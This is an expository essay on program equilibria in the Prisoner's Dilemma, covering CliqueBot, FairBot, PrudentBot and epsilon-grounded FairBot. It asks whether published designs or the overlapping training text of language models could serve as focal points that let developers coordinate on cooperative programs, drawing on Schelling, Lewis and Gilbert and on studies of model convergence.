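# Published Designs and Shared Training Text as Guides to Choosing Cooperative Programs

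## Programs that read each other's code, and the problem of choosing one

In a program game, each player submits a computer program that reads the other program's source code and then chooses the player's action. Economists and computer scientists have studied such games since the 1980s, mostly using the Prisoner's Dilemma, because access to source code makes stable cooperation possible in a single round, which it is not in the ordinary game. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, suggest program games as a model for AI agents whose code is open to others, for smart contracts (agreements that run as code) and for institutions that work by public rules.

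Many different programs can sustain cooperation, but some do so only if both players submit the same one. Developers who can talk beforehand will agree on a program, but those who cannot must guess what the other side will write, and it is not obvious what would make their guesses match.

### The game

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses the following payoffs for the Prisoner's Dilemma. The first number in each cell is Player 1's payoff.

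| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the table, cooperating adds 3 to the other player's payoff, and defecting adds 1 to one's own. A player therefore gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does. Two players who can see nothing of each other both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

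In the program version, a player writes a program that takes the opponent's code as input and returns "cooperate", "defect" or a probability of each. A program that runs forever counts as taking a default action, such as defection. The program can also refer to its own code. If the rules don't give it access to that code, the player can write a quine, a program that reproduces its own text. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld, the computer scientist who wrote the 2022 note, gives an example of where such a game might occur. A charity lets an AI system decide how much to give to other charities and shows them the system's source code.

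In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) defined the concept that nearly all later work uses. A program equilibrium is a set of submitted programs in which no player gains by switching programs while the others keep theirs. It is an ordinary Nash equilibrium of a game in which the players choose programs.

### Four programs that cooperate with their own copies

The oldest design is CliqueBot, also called Cooperate with Copies:

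```
CliqueBot(opponent):
    if opponent's code = my code: cooperate
    else: defect
```

Two copies of CliqueBot, a one-line program, cooperate and earn 3 each. If one player switches to a different program, CliqueBot defects and that player earns at most 1. So the pair is a program equilibrium.

That line is also CliqueBot's weakness. Suppose two developers both choose CliqueBot, and the second types an extra space after the word "if". Each program compares the two texts, finds a difference and defects. Both players get 1 instead of 3 because of a character that has no effect on what either program computes. Oesterheld gives this example in the interview with Filan, along with one in which a developer writes the same rule the other way round ("if the programs differ, defect, else cooperate"). *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) describes the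 same failure with a changed comment, and Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes it with a program in a different programming language.

The mismatch is also awkward to repair. Either developer would gain by adopting the other's exact text, but if both do so at once, they swap texts and still don't match.

A more forgiving program has to respond to what the opponent does and ignore how the opponent's author typed it. FairBot, as Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, define it, does this by searching for a proof:

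```
FairBot(opponent):
    if there is a proof that opponent(FairBot) = cooperate: cooperate
    else: defect
```

The proofs are in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Spaces and comments no longer matter, since they do not change what anyone can prove about a program's output. Two FairBots cooperate, even though each must first prove something about the other, because a result in logic called Löb's theorem guarantees that the required proof exists. FairBot is also unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates with a program that defects against it, provided that Peano arithmetic proves only true statements. The version above could search forever, but a runnable version stops after checking all proofs up to some length. It still cooperates with its own copy if that length is large enough.

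FairBot does leave money on the table. Against CooperateBot, the program that always cooperates, it finds its proof, cooperates and earns 3 where defecting would have earned 4. PrudentBot, from the same paper, adds a second test, which uses DefectBot, the program that always defects:

```
PrudentBot(opponent):
    if there is a proof that opponent(PrudentBot) = cooperate
       and a proof that opponent(DefectBot) = defect: cooperate
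    else: defect
```

CooperateBot fails the second test because it cooperates even with DefectBot. PrudentBot therefore defects against it and collects 4. A copy of PrudentBot passes both tests. The pseudocode doesn't show that the second proof must use a stronger system than the first: arithmetic plus the assumption that arithmetic is consistent. Barasz and colleagues point out that a variant without the stronger system cannot cooperate with itself. Someone who reconstructed PrudentBot from a one-sentence description could easily miss this requirement.

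The last of the four avoids proofs and runs the opponent's code. A naive program of this kind ("run the opponent on me and copy its action") never finishes against its own copy, because each run starts another. ε-grounded FairBot breaks the loop with a biased coin:

```
ε-grounded FairBot(opponent):
    with probability ε: cooperate
    otherwise: run opponent(me) and copy its action
```

When the program faces its own copy, it produces a chain of simulations inside simulations. Every link has probability ε of ending the chain, so the average number of nested simulations is (1 − ε)/ε, which is nine when ε is 0.1. The link that ends the chain cooperates and each link above it copies that move, so the programs cooperate with certainty. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates first and then copies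 the opponent's last move. Cooper and colleagues stress that the program also has a practical advantage, because one can run a large neural network even when nobody can prove anything about its output.

The coin has a price, because the program sometimes cooperates without looking. A player who submits DefectBot against it gets 4 with probability ε. The rest of the time the simulation reveals the defection, the program defects back, and the player gets 1. The defector's expected payoff is

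4ε + 1·(1 − ε) = 1 + 3ε.

With ε = 0.1, defecting earns 1.3, far below the 3 that cooperation earns. The two are equal at ε = 2/3, and above that defecting earns more (3.4 at ε = 0.8), so ε must not exceed 2/3. Defecting only some of the time does not get around this limit. Raising one's probability of cooperating from 0 to 1 loses 1 and gains 3(1 − ε). Both amounts grow in proportion to that probability, so any probability in between earns something between the two extremes.

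| Program | What it checks | Against its own copy | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CliqueBot | the opponent's text | cooperates | defects | defects |
| FairBot | a proof of the opponent's action | cooperates | cooperates | defects |
| PrudentBot | the same proof, plus one about DefectBot | cooperates | defects | defects |
| ε-grounded FairBot | a simulation of the opponent | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates with probability ε |

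### Why theory does not choose for the players

Each of the four designs forms a program equilibrium with its own copy, and in each case both players earn 3. Game theory doesn't determine which design is right. The difficulty begins with choosing an outcome, before the choice of program.

Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for program equilibria: they can produce any achievable payoffs that give each player at least what they could secure if everyone else tried to punish them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, that amount is 1. The proof uses a generalised CliqueBot, which plays its part in a fixed plan if all the programs match and punishes the author of any program that differs. The plan need not be fair. In one of Oesterheld's examples, one player cooperates 60 percent of the time while the other always cooperates. With these payoffs, the first player expects 3.4 and the second 1.8. The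 second player has no reason to switch, because any other program would lead to permanent defection and a payoff of 1. Two DefectBots are also an equilibrium, and Oesterheld told Filan that "in some sense, almost everything can happen."

Even if both developers want the outcome where each gets 3, they still have to choose a program, and with exact-match programs they must both choose the same text. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, describe the simplest form of this problem, the pure coordination game. Two players each pick one of n options, and both get a reward if and only if they pick the same one. Every match is an equilibrium, and all are equally good. A player who ignores what the options are called has no reason to prefer any of them and can only pick at random, which succeeds with probability 1/n. No player can guarantee a higher success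 rate without knowing how the other will choose. If there were fifty equally natural ways to type CliqueBot, two developers picking at random would match 2 percent of the time and expect 1.04 each, barely more than from plain defection.

Most specialists would expect sensible developers to drop CliqueBot and write something robust. Oesterheld's 2018 paper calls the exact-copy equilibrium "fragile and unlikely to be realized in practice". But the preference for robustness does not come from the equilibrium concept, under which a pair of CliqueBots is as good as a pair of FairBots. In the interview, Oesterheld conceded that robustness here is an intuition that nobody has turned into a formal solution concept, and recalled a game theorist at a conference who found this strange. Barasz and colleagues looked for a sense in which one proof-based program could be the best of its class, and ran into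 several obstacles. So a developer who wants a robust program still has to choose among FairBot, PrudentBot, ε-grounded FairBot and their many variants, and equilibrium theory does not determine which one.

### Focal points

People often solve problems like this by using what the theory leaves out, the names and associations of the options. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described asking students where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York City if neither could contact the other. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. A library would have worked just as well if both people had gone there, but Grand Central stood out to the students, and they could expect it to stand out to someone else. Schelling later told the Richmond Fed that the exercise was meant to find out "if people could coordinate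 without any communication".

An option of this kind is called a focal point. People converge on it without communicating because it stands out to all of them, a quality known as salience. In *The Nature of Salience*, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) tested Schelling's idea in controlled experiments and distinguished several ways salience can work.

Primary salience is what comes to mind when nothing depends on matching. Someone asked to name a positive whole number may just think of 7. Secondary salience is what a person expects to come to other people's minds. If the same person is rewarded for matching a stranger, they may say 7 again because they guess that most people think of 7. Someone whose favourite is 23 may also say 7 for that reason. Schelling salience comes from a rule that singles out one option, and it needs no guess about anybody's first thought. For example, 1 is the smallest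 positive whole number, so a player looking for a rule that a stranger would also find may say 1, even if hardly anyone names it spontaneously.

Researchers have not settled which of these kinds of reasoning people use. *Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010) compared two theories. In cognitive hierarchy theory, players coordinate through shared beliefs about each other's unreflective inclinations, which is close to secondary salience. In the theory of team reasoning, they ask, roughly, what rule would serve them as a pair. One experiment strongly supported team reasoning and the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory.

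Different kinds of salience can lead to different program designs. A developer with a background in logic might think of proof search first (primary salience) and yet expect a typical programmer to run the opponent's code (secondary salience). A developer who looks for a rule also needs the other developer to use the same one, because two developers who follow different reasonable rules coordinate no better than two who guess. For example, "take the design that appeared first" leads to CliqueBot, but "take the design that tolerates the most variation in the opponent" leads to a different design.

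### Measuring agreement

It helps to have a number for how well two choosers coordinate. Ballestero and colleagues use the agreement rate, the probability that two independent choosers give the same answer. If the first chooser picks option i with probability pᵢ and the second with probability qᵢ, then the agreement rate is the inner product of the two distributions:

agreement rate = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₙqₙ.

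Take an invented case with three designs. The first developer would choose them with probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the second with probabilities (0.5, 0.1, 0.4). The agreement rate is

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.30 + 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.37.

Both developers favour the same design, and each chooses it with a probability of at least one half. Even so, their chance of choosing the same design is only 0.37, hardly better than the 0.33 that random picking among three options would give, because each acts on the shared leaning only some of the time. If the second developer knew the first one's probabilities and always chose the favourite, the chance would rise to 0.6, and if both always chose it, the chance would be 1. Secondary salience can turn a common inclination into a common choice, provided that each side expects the other to reason the same way.

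Schelling's own numbers show the same gap. When pairs of people had to match on "heads" or "tails", 16 of 22 people in the first role and 15 of 22 in the second said heads. These are clear majorities, but a random pair with one person from each role would match only about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if both tossed coins.

For programs that need an exact match, a match gives each player 3 and a mismatch gives 1. With agreement rate a, each player's expected payoff is therefore 3a + (1 − a) = 1 + 2a, which is 1.74 when a is 0.37. This formula holds only if every mismatch ends in mutual defection, as it does between differing CliqueBots. If two different designs can cooperate with each other, the expected payoff is higher than the formula gives.

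The agreement rate also depends on what counts as the same answer. If two developers are both certain to choose CliqueBot, comparing their designs gives a rate of 1, but the rate could be close to 0 if one compares the programs' texts, as CliqueBot does.

### Two possible sources of agreement

Published precedent might also push the rate up. A design has precedent when it stands out because others are known to have chosen or published it before. The designs above have names, pseudocode and proofs in the literature, and a developer who has read about FairBot may expect other developers in the same position to have read about it too. But the people who will write the programs may not know this literature, since a design can be famous among specialists in program games and unknown to most engineers. Even specialists have several famous designs to choose from.

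The other proposed source is shared training text. Developers increasingly have AI models write their code or act for them, and Ballestero and colleagues cite the models' similar training data as one reason to expect them to converge on the same action. Two models trained on much the same text might choose the same option, even if neither developer has read a paper on program games. It is unclear how far this overlap extends. Models differ in their training, and their users differ in language and in the instructions they give. Ballestero and colleagues restricted their human subjects to people in the United States, on the grounds that culture may be crucial for coordination. A model that can describe FairBot correctly when asked may also still write a different program when told only to produce one that does well.

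## The case that published designs become the default

The case for publication rests on an account of precedent in the philosopher David Lewis's *Convention* (1969), which builds on Schelling's matching games. In one of Lewis's examples, the telephone system in Oberlin, Ohio, for a time cut off local calls without warning after three minutes. If both people called back, each got a busy signal, and if neither did, the conversation was over. The convention was that the original caller called back. The opposite rule would have worked as well, but nobody gained by following it while everyone else expected the original caller to call back.

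Sugden, in *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone*, retraces Lewis's explanation of why people repeat a precedent, an option that stands out "because we reached it last time". Some people repeat it only because they have no better idea. Others repeat it because they expect the people they deal with to do so, or because they think those people expect them to. They all make the same choice, and each success gives the next pair more reason to repeat it.

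Schelling had already argued that players should use details of this kind. People who let the word "heads" sway them match more often than people who toss coins, and advice on how to play is no good if people do better without it. A design's publication history is another such detail. It doesn't change the payoff table, but it can set a published design apart from an equally good unpublished one.

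### How sure a developer needs to be

Suppose a developer must choose between design A, which is in the literature, and design B, which is not. Each cooperates with its own copies and defects against the other. If the developer thinks that the other side will submit A with probability p, and B otherwise, the expected payoffs are

submit A: 3p + 1·(1 − p) = 1 + 2p

submit B: 3·(1 − p) + 1·p = 3 − 2p.

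A is the better choice when p is above one half. This threshold doesn't depend on the specific values 3 and 1, as long as a match on A is worth the same as a match on B. If a match on A were worth only 2.5, p would have to be above 4/7, or about 57 percent.

With more than two designs, A is the best choice as long as it is likelier than each of the others. If the developer gives A a 10 percent chance and ninety other designs 1 percent each, A earns 1.20 on average and each of the others earns 1.02. Precedent is enough to make A the best choice here, although the developers will probably still fail to match.

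It takes very little to get past the threshold. Suppose that a share s of developers copy A out of a paper without further thought, and that everybody knows this. The rest calculate. A calculating developer who has no idea what the other calculators will do might start by treating them as equally likely to submit A or B, which gives

p = s + (1 − s)/2 = (1 + s)/2.

If s is 0.1, p is 0.55 and A is the better choice. The other calculators can work this out too, so they also submit A, and p rises to 1. Any s above zero has this effect. A design could therefore become the default even if few people copy it automatically, provided that everyone knows about those few and no rival design has more automatic copiers.

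Sugden finds the same tipping point in a model of people who learn from repeated phone calls that get cut off. Both the caller and the person called do better by calling back whenever fewer than half of the people in the other role do so. An even split is an equilibrium, but a small accidental lean toward one rule grows until everyone follows it.

Program games differ from these models, though, because Lewis's precedents are past cases in which people coordinated, while a published design is a proposal, usually with a proof attached. Someone who reads about FairBot learns that two copies of it would cooperate, but not that two strangers once submitted it and did well.

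### Gilbert's objection

In the calculation, the published design has an advantage only because of the copiers. Without them (s = 0), p stays at one half, both designs earn 2, and the developer has no reason to prefer the published one. Gilbert (1989), in *Rationality and Salience*, reached the same conclusion by argument for perfectly rational players who know nothing about each other's habits.

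Gilbert imagines two kidnapped strangers, Sally and Joe, in separate cells. Each has four buttons, marked red, blue, yellow and purple, and they go free only if both press the same colour. Shortly before they choose, both hear a radio announcer say that the tablecloths, the waiters' jackets and all the food at the president's birthday party will be red. Red now stands out, and both of them know that it does. Sally should press red if Joe will, but when she tries to work out what he will do, she finds that his choice depends in the same way on hers, so neither has learned anything about which button the other will press.

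The philosopher Jane Heal argued that each player has a good reason to choose the salient option, because it is the easiest and most reliable way to coordinate. Gilbert replies that blue would work just as well if both pressed blue. Calling red more reliable assumes that people tend to choose what stands out, which is a fact about human psychology and doesn't follow from rationality alone. David Gauthier suggested that the players could redescribe their problem as a choice between the salient option and picking at random, and in that smaller problem the salient option is clearly better. Gilbert answers that the same problem recurs, since Sally has reason to redescribe the problem this way only if Joe does too.

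Gilbert had used the same type of argument about successful precedents in earlier work, so it applies to published designs as well. Her objection seems correct but narrow. She accepts that people tend to choose what stands out, and that anyone who knows this about the other player has a good reason to do the same. She objects only that a positive s cannot be derived from rationality alone. Whether s is positive is an empirical question, and the answer depends on whether developers copy published designs and whether other developers know that they do.

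One of Gilbert's variations poses a problem for CliqueBot, the oldest design. Suppose the radio announcer says that Sally and Joe both have a phobia of red and will avoid it at any cost. Red then stands out even more, but it is a bad choice for the same reason. CliqueBot's users need a shared default more than anyone, because their programs must match exactly, but CliqueBot is famous largely as an example of what not to submit. Oesterheld calls its equilibrium brittle, and Levine calls the program "a poor citizen".

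### Drawing the same lesson from the record

People who are willing to follow precedent must still agree on what the precedent is. No two situations are exactly alike, so following an earlier case means choosing some respect in which the new one resembles it. Lewis noted that there are always countless resemblances to choose from. If people did not happen to notice the same few, he wrote, "precedents would always be completely ambiguous and worthless".

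Sugden illustrates the problem with a newcomer to Oberlin whose calls have been cut off four times. Each time, the newcomer had made the original call, called back, and got through at once. Then somebody calls the newcomer and the line goes dead. The newcomer's experience fits both "the caller calls back" and "I call back". The newcomer should wait under the first rule, which is the town's convention, but call back under the second.

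The record of program designs is ambiguous in the same way. Researchers first published CliqueBot, then FairBot, then PrudentBot. A developer who knows this history might decide to submit FairBot because people discuss it most. The developer might instead conclude "submit the newest design that repairs a fault in the earlier ones" or "submit something based on proofs". All three rules follow precedent, but they lead to different programs.

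Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden made the role of shared generalisation explicit in *Common Knowledge, Salience and Convention* (2003), a reconstruction of Lewis's game theory. Vromen (2023), in *Reasoning with reasons*, sets out the steps, which can be applied to FairBot as follows. Let A be the fact that the FairBot paper has been out for years and that developers in the field read it. Lewis requires three things:

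1. Every developer has reason to believe A.
2. A gives every developer reason to believe that the others also have reason to believe A.
3. A gives every developer reason to believe that the others will submit FairBot.

From the first and third conditions, I have reason to expect FairBot from you. To go further, I must also assume that you and I share background information and standards of inductive reasoning. I can then infer that you draw the same conclusion from A as I do and therefore expect FairBot from me. I can then infer that you have reason to think that I expect it from you, and so on without limit.

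For Cubitt and Sugden, a person has "reason to believe" whatever follows in the logic of reasoning that person accepts, including their rules for generalising from experience. Two people who accept different rules can therefore draw different expectations from the same public fact. This partly answers Gilbert, because shared habits of inference supply what Sally and Joe lacked. But it also limits the precedent argument to people who share those habits and have reason to think they do.

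Vromen objects that this interpretation does not allow for a person with reasons on both sides. The standard example is Richard Nixon. He was a Quaker, which is a reason to think he was a pacifist, but he was also a Republican, which is a reason to think he was not. Developers can easily be in this position. The papers that treat proof search as standard give them a reason to expect FairBot, but running a program is much easier than proving things about it, which gives them a reason to expect simulation.

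According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), Brian Skyrms argues from evolutionary models that conventions don't need salience, because chance can decide which one a population settles on. Those models need many rounds of play, however, and developers who submit a program once have no rounds to learn from. Sugden adds that even learners with a long history must agree on which patterns to continue, which is itself a coordination problem.

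### What researchers have published, and under which names

CliqueBot has the longest record. Oesterheld traces it to R. Preston McAfee's *Effective Computability in Economic Decisions* (1984) and J. V. Howard's article in *Theory and Decision* (1988). Ariel Rubinstein presented it again in *Modeling Bounded Rationality* (1998), and Tennenholtz did so in 2004. Later authors disagree on whom to credit. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues attribute it to Tennenholtz in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026).

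FairBot began as unpublished work by Vladimir Slepnev, who described a version in a 2010 forum post, writing as cousin_it. Barasz and colleagues published it in 2014. In 2019 Andrew Critch analysed the version with a limit on proof length and called it DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Oesterheld's article on ε-grounded FairBot appeared in *Theory and Decision* the same year. Since then "FairBot" has referred to two quite different programs, and Oesterheld's 2022 note uses the name DUPOC for the older one to distinguish them. In 2022 Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell added CIMCIC, which cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the opponent's.

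Two papers from autumn 2026 show which programs a newcomer would now take to be standard. Levine, writing for mathematicians, introduces CliqueBot, explains its weakness, and then uses FairBot with unlimited proof search as the main example. Levine next covers Critch's bounded version and gives a paragraph to a third family, simulation-based programs, noting that their proponents find them more robust and "less mind-bending". Duclaux and colleagues call DupocBot, Critch's bounded version, "the canonical example of a provability-based program". They mention simulation only in a footnote, on the grounds that programs which naively simulate each other can run forever, although ε-grounded FairBot does not have that problem.

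The two papers favour the same idea under different names and in different versions. A developer who read both would have good reason to expect another reader to use proof search, but much less reason to expect any particular program. Even someone who settles on DupocBot still has to choose its maximum proof length. Duclaux and colleagues narrow the choice somewhat by fixing a concrete proof system and writing the framework in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Code that others can copy is a better precedent for an exact match than a prose description.

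### Fame, or a shortage of alternatives

FairBot's repeated appearance might have nothing to do with fame. If very few programs do the job, people who look for one will keep finding the same one whether or not they have read about it. The forum post *Is there only one FairBot?* raises this possibility. It describes three formulas for FairBot, from the 2014 paper, Slepnev's earlier post, and a condition for cooperation devised by James Payor, that looked different but turned out to be equivalent.

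Some notation from provability logic makes it possible to see how that can happen. Take one program and one opponent, and let P mean "the program cooperates" and Q "the opponent cooperates with it". A box in front of a statement means that Peano arithmetic proves the statement, so □Q means "there is a proof that the opponent cooperates". FairBot's rule is

P ↔ □Q,

where ↔ means "if and only if". CIMCIC's rule looks different:

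P ↔ □(P → Q).

Yet with unlimited proof search the two come to the same thing. If there is a proof of Q, it immediately gives a proof of "P implies Q", so CIMCIC cooperates. In the other direction, suppose CIMCIC cooperates. Then there is a proof that P implies Q. There is also a proof of P, because arithmetic can verify that a search which succeeded did succeed. Putting the two proofs together gives a proof of Q. CIMCIC therefore cooperates exactly when Q is provable, which is FairBot's rule. (With a limit on proof length the two can come apart, because the combined proof is longer than either of its parts.)

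The question in the post was whether every unexploitable program that cooperates with its own copy and has "rank zero" is FairBot. A program has rank zero if its rule considers only how the opponent treats that program. PrudentBot does not have rank zero, because its rule also considers how the opponent treats DefectBot.

A commenter who worked on the question with the AI model Claude found that the answer is yes for rules of modal depth 1, in which no box stands inside another. Such a rule can depend only on whether arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates, whether it proves that the opponent defects, and whether it proves a contradiction. That leaves four possible situations:

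| What arithmetic proves about the opponent | Can an unexploitable program cooperate? |
| --- | --- |
| Neither move | No, the opponent might defect |
| Only that it cooperates | Yes |
| Only that it defects | No |
| Both, because arithmetic is inconsistent | Yes, since this never actually happens |

A rule assigns a move to each situation, so there are sixteen rules. A rule must defect in the two rows marked "No", which leaves four. One of them always defects. Another cooperates only if arithmetic is inconsistent, so in practice it always defects too. The third cooperates if there is a proof that the opponent cooperates and arithmetic is consistent. It does not cooperate with its own copy, because a proof that the copy cooperates would yield a proof that arithmetic is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent arithmetic has no such proof. The last rule, FairBot,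 cooperates in both "Yes" rows, and by Löb's theorem it cooperates with its copy.

At depth 2 the uniqueness disappears. The commenter's counterexample is

P ↔ □□Q,

a program that cooperates if arithmetic proves that arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates. It cooperates with its own copy, again by Löb's theorem. It is also unexploitable: since arithmetic proves only true statements, a proof that a proof exists means that one does exist, and then the opponent really cooperates. But it is not FairBot under another name, and PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot while defecting against this variant. Three or more boxes in a row give further counterexamples, so the supply is endless.

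There are therefore few alternatives among the simplest proof-based programs. A developer who wants a safe one will arrive at FairBot's rule without having heard of it. This explanation covers little else. It gives no reason except simplicity to stop at one box, and neither PrudentBot nor ε-grounded FairBot belongs to the class in which FairBot is unique. It also determines only a rule, whereas programs like CliqueBot need identical text to cooperate.

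The history of rediscovery is also weaker evidence than it looks. Barasz and colleagues cite Slepnev, so they did not discover FairBot independently. Payor's condition is therefore a better candidate for an independent discovery. McAfee, Howard, Rubinstein and Tennenholtz may each have thought of CliqueBot separately, since the idea can be stated in one line.

If published designs become the default because they are famous, people who have never read the papers should rarely write FairBot. If the reason is scarcity, they should write it about as often as specialists do. Tournament entries and programs written by AI models can help test which explanation is right.

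## The case that models trained on overlapping text share the same defaults

A published design can guide only the developers who know about it. Shared training text, the other proposed source of agreement, doesn't have this limit, because language models learn from far more text than any developer could read.

### How shared text could lead to shared answers

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. When someone asks it to name a city or a sorting algorithm, it assigns a probability to each possible answer and draws one from that distribution. Two models trained on similar text should have similar distributions.

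Two models with similar distributions will match often only if both strongly favour the same answers. If both choose evenly among the same ten answers, they agree only 10 percent of the time.

Companies seldom disclose what they train on, but there is good evidence that their training text overlaps. Many training sets start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) reports that two teams independently kept 9.19 billion of the same Turkish tokens from it. But in Arabic, a collection of academic PDFs shared almost no text with the other sources. That may matter for program games, since much of the literature is academic papers. For commercial models, the evidence comes from books they can reproduce. According to *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), models from three companies had memorised the same books to similar degrees, with correlations of at least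 0.90, and often the same words within them.

The strong preferences seem to come from this text too. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, took a version of Meta's Llama model that had learned only to predict text and trained it on about a thousand examples of instructions and answers. Thirty of these showed the format of a metaphor, without using any of the topics or comparisons under study. That was enough to bring out a favourite comparison for four of the five topics. The team then added one example that compared time to a sandwich. The model didn't adopt it, and 48 percent of its metaphors about time still used a river. When the added example used a comparison that the model already favoured, that comparison's share rose to between 48 and 92 percent, depending on the topic. The model adopted the sandwich comparison only after the example was repeated five to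 seven times.

If program designs work like metaphors, a little extra training will strengthen a model's existing default, while a rarely discussed design will stay rare unless a company deliberately repeats it. Fortier and colleagues saw similar convergence when models had to name a sorting algorithm, a task closer to choosing a program. But they found that frequency in the training text does not by itself predict which answer a model converges on, so counting how often FairBot and CliqueBot appear online cannot alone identify the models' default.

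### Similar answers with no reward for matching

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the embeddings on a scale where 1 is the maximum. Answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. The largest group of metaphors about time, drawn from many models, compared time to a river.

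Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to the same request will look alike whatever ideas they express, because they share a topic and form. They collected pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, and 20 to 32 percent of those pairs still scored above 0.8 for similarity. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so the objection explains only part of the similarity.

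The finding that models favor the river as a metaphor for time also withstands the objection. The river appeared in 80.5 percent of the answers that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from 15 newer models, and in 90.2 percent of a set of answers that Jiang's team shared with them. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, so most topics would give lower figures. These percentages are more useful here than similarity scores because they measure how often models make the same choice. At 90 percent, two randomly drawn answers would both use the river about 81 percent of the time, although the sentences around it would nearly always differ.

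Wenger and Kenett (2026), in *Large language models are homogeneously creative*, compared models' answers with people's, which Jiang and colleagues did not do. In the preprint of that study, *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025), they gave three creativity tests to 102 people and to seven models from seven companies, and measured the distance between answers (0 means identical in meaning). The models' answers were closer in meaning to each other than the people's were on all three tests. The average distance was 0.459 between models and 0.738 between people for unusual uses of everyday objects, 0.534 and 0.835 for chains of associated words, and 0.665 and 0.819 for lists of unrelated words. Llama models were hardly closer to each other than models from different companies were (0.441 against 0.445).

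Models from different companies have also grown more alike. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, tested 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. The average distance between different companies' models on the unusual-uses test fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. It fell less on the requests from Jiang's study, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Shared data could explain the convergence, but so could companies' practice of training models on the output of other models.

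Models can agree on factual questions because they are right, so their mistakes are better evidence of what they share. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, the two chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Some of this agreement may not come from shared text, because some wrong options are tempting to anyone who half knows the subject.

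A similar result about forecasts is weaker than it looks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. The error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Suppose that half the events happen, which gives the outcomes a variance of 0.25, and that two forecasters make unrelated guesses with a variance of 0.05. Their errors will still have a correlation of

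0.25 / (0.25 + 0.05) = 0.83,

although the forecasters have nothing in common.

### What changes when matching pays

These studies measure habits, but a developer's model might match more often than habit alone would allow if it knows that it has to match someone. Ballestero and colleagues tested habit and deliberate matching separately with twelve open questions, such as "name a city", "name a disease" and "name a positive number". The experiment had three arms. In the picking arm, any valid answer would do. In the coordination arm, a player earned a reward only for giving the same answer as an unseen partner, and in the divergence arm only for giving a different one.

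Sixteen models from seven companies answered each question 50 times in each arm, for a total of 28,800 answers. Each of the 301 human subjects took part in one arm and could earn a one-dollar bonus. Models were partnered only with models, and people only with people. The average agreement rates were as follows.

| Partners | Picking | Coordination | Divergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
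| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

Different models matched each other more often with no incentive to than people did when money depended on it. If these coordination rates (a) carried over to programs that need an exact match, the expected payoff, 1 + 2a, would be 2.44 for developers who use the same model, 2.04 for those who use different models, and 1.62 for people choosing by themselves.

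The table probably understates the effect of the reward, because the models were told to think thoroughly in the coordination and divergence arms but not in the picking arm. When Ballestero and colleagues repeated the picking arm with that instruction, using the 14 models still available, agreement fell to 45 percent for copies and 26 percent for different models. Careful thought makes the answers more varied when nothing depends on matching. With a reward for matching, different models agree about twice as often.

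The answers to "name a positive number" show that the models did more than repeat their habits. In the picking arm, 37 percent of the answers were 7, 33 percent were 42, and only 5.8 percent were 1. In the coordination arm, 78.8 percent were 1. A model that relied on habit, or on a guess about other models' habits, would have answered 7. The choice of 1 instead suggests Schelling salience, a rule that singles out one option. The chance that two answers drawn at random from all the models' answers match rises from about 26 percent in the picking arm to about 64 percent in the coordination arm.

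Looking for a rule can also make a match less likely. When the models had to match on a letter of the alphabet, 50 percent of the answers were "e", the most common letter in English, and 46 percent were "a", the first letter. Both rules are sensible, but two answers drawn at random would match only about 46 percent of the time. Among people, 73 percent chose "a", and a random pair would match about 54 percent of the time. Models choosing a program design could easily split in the same way.

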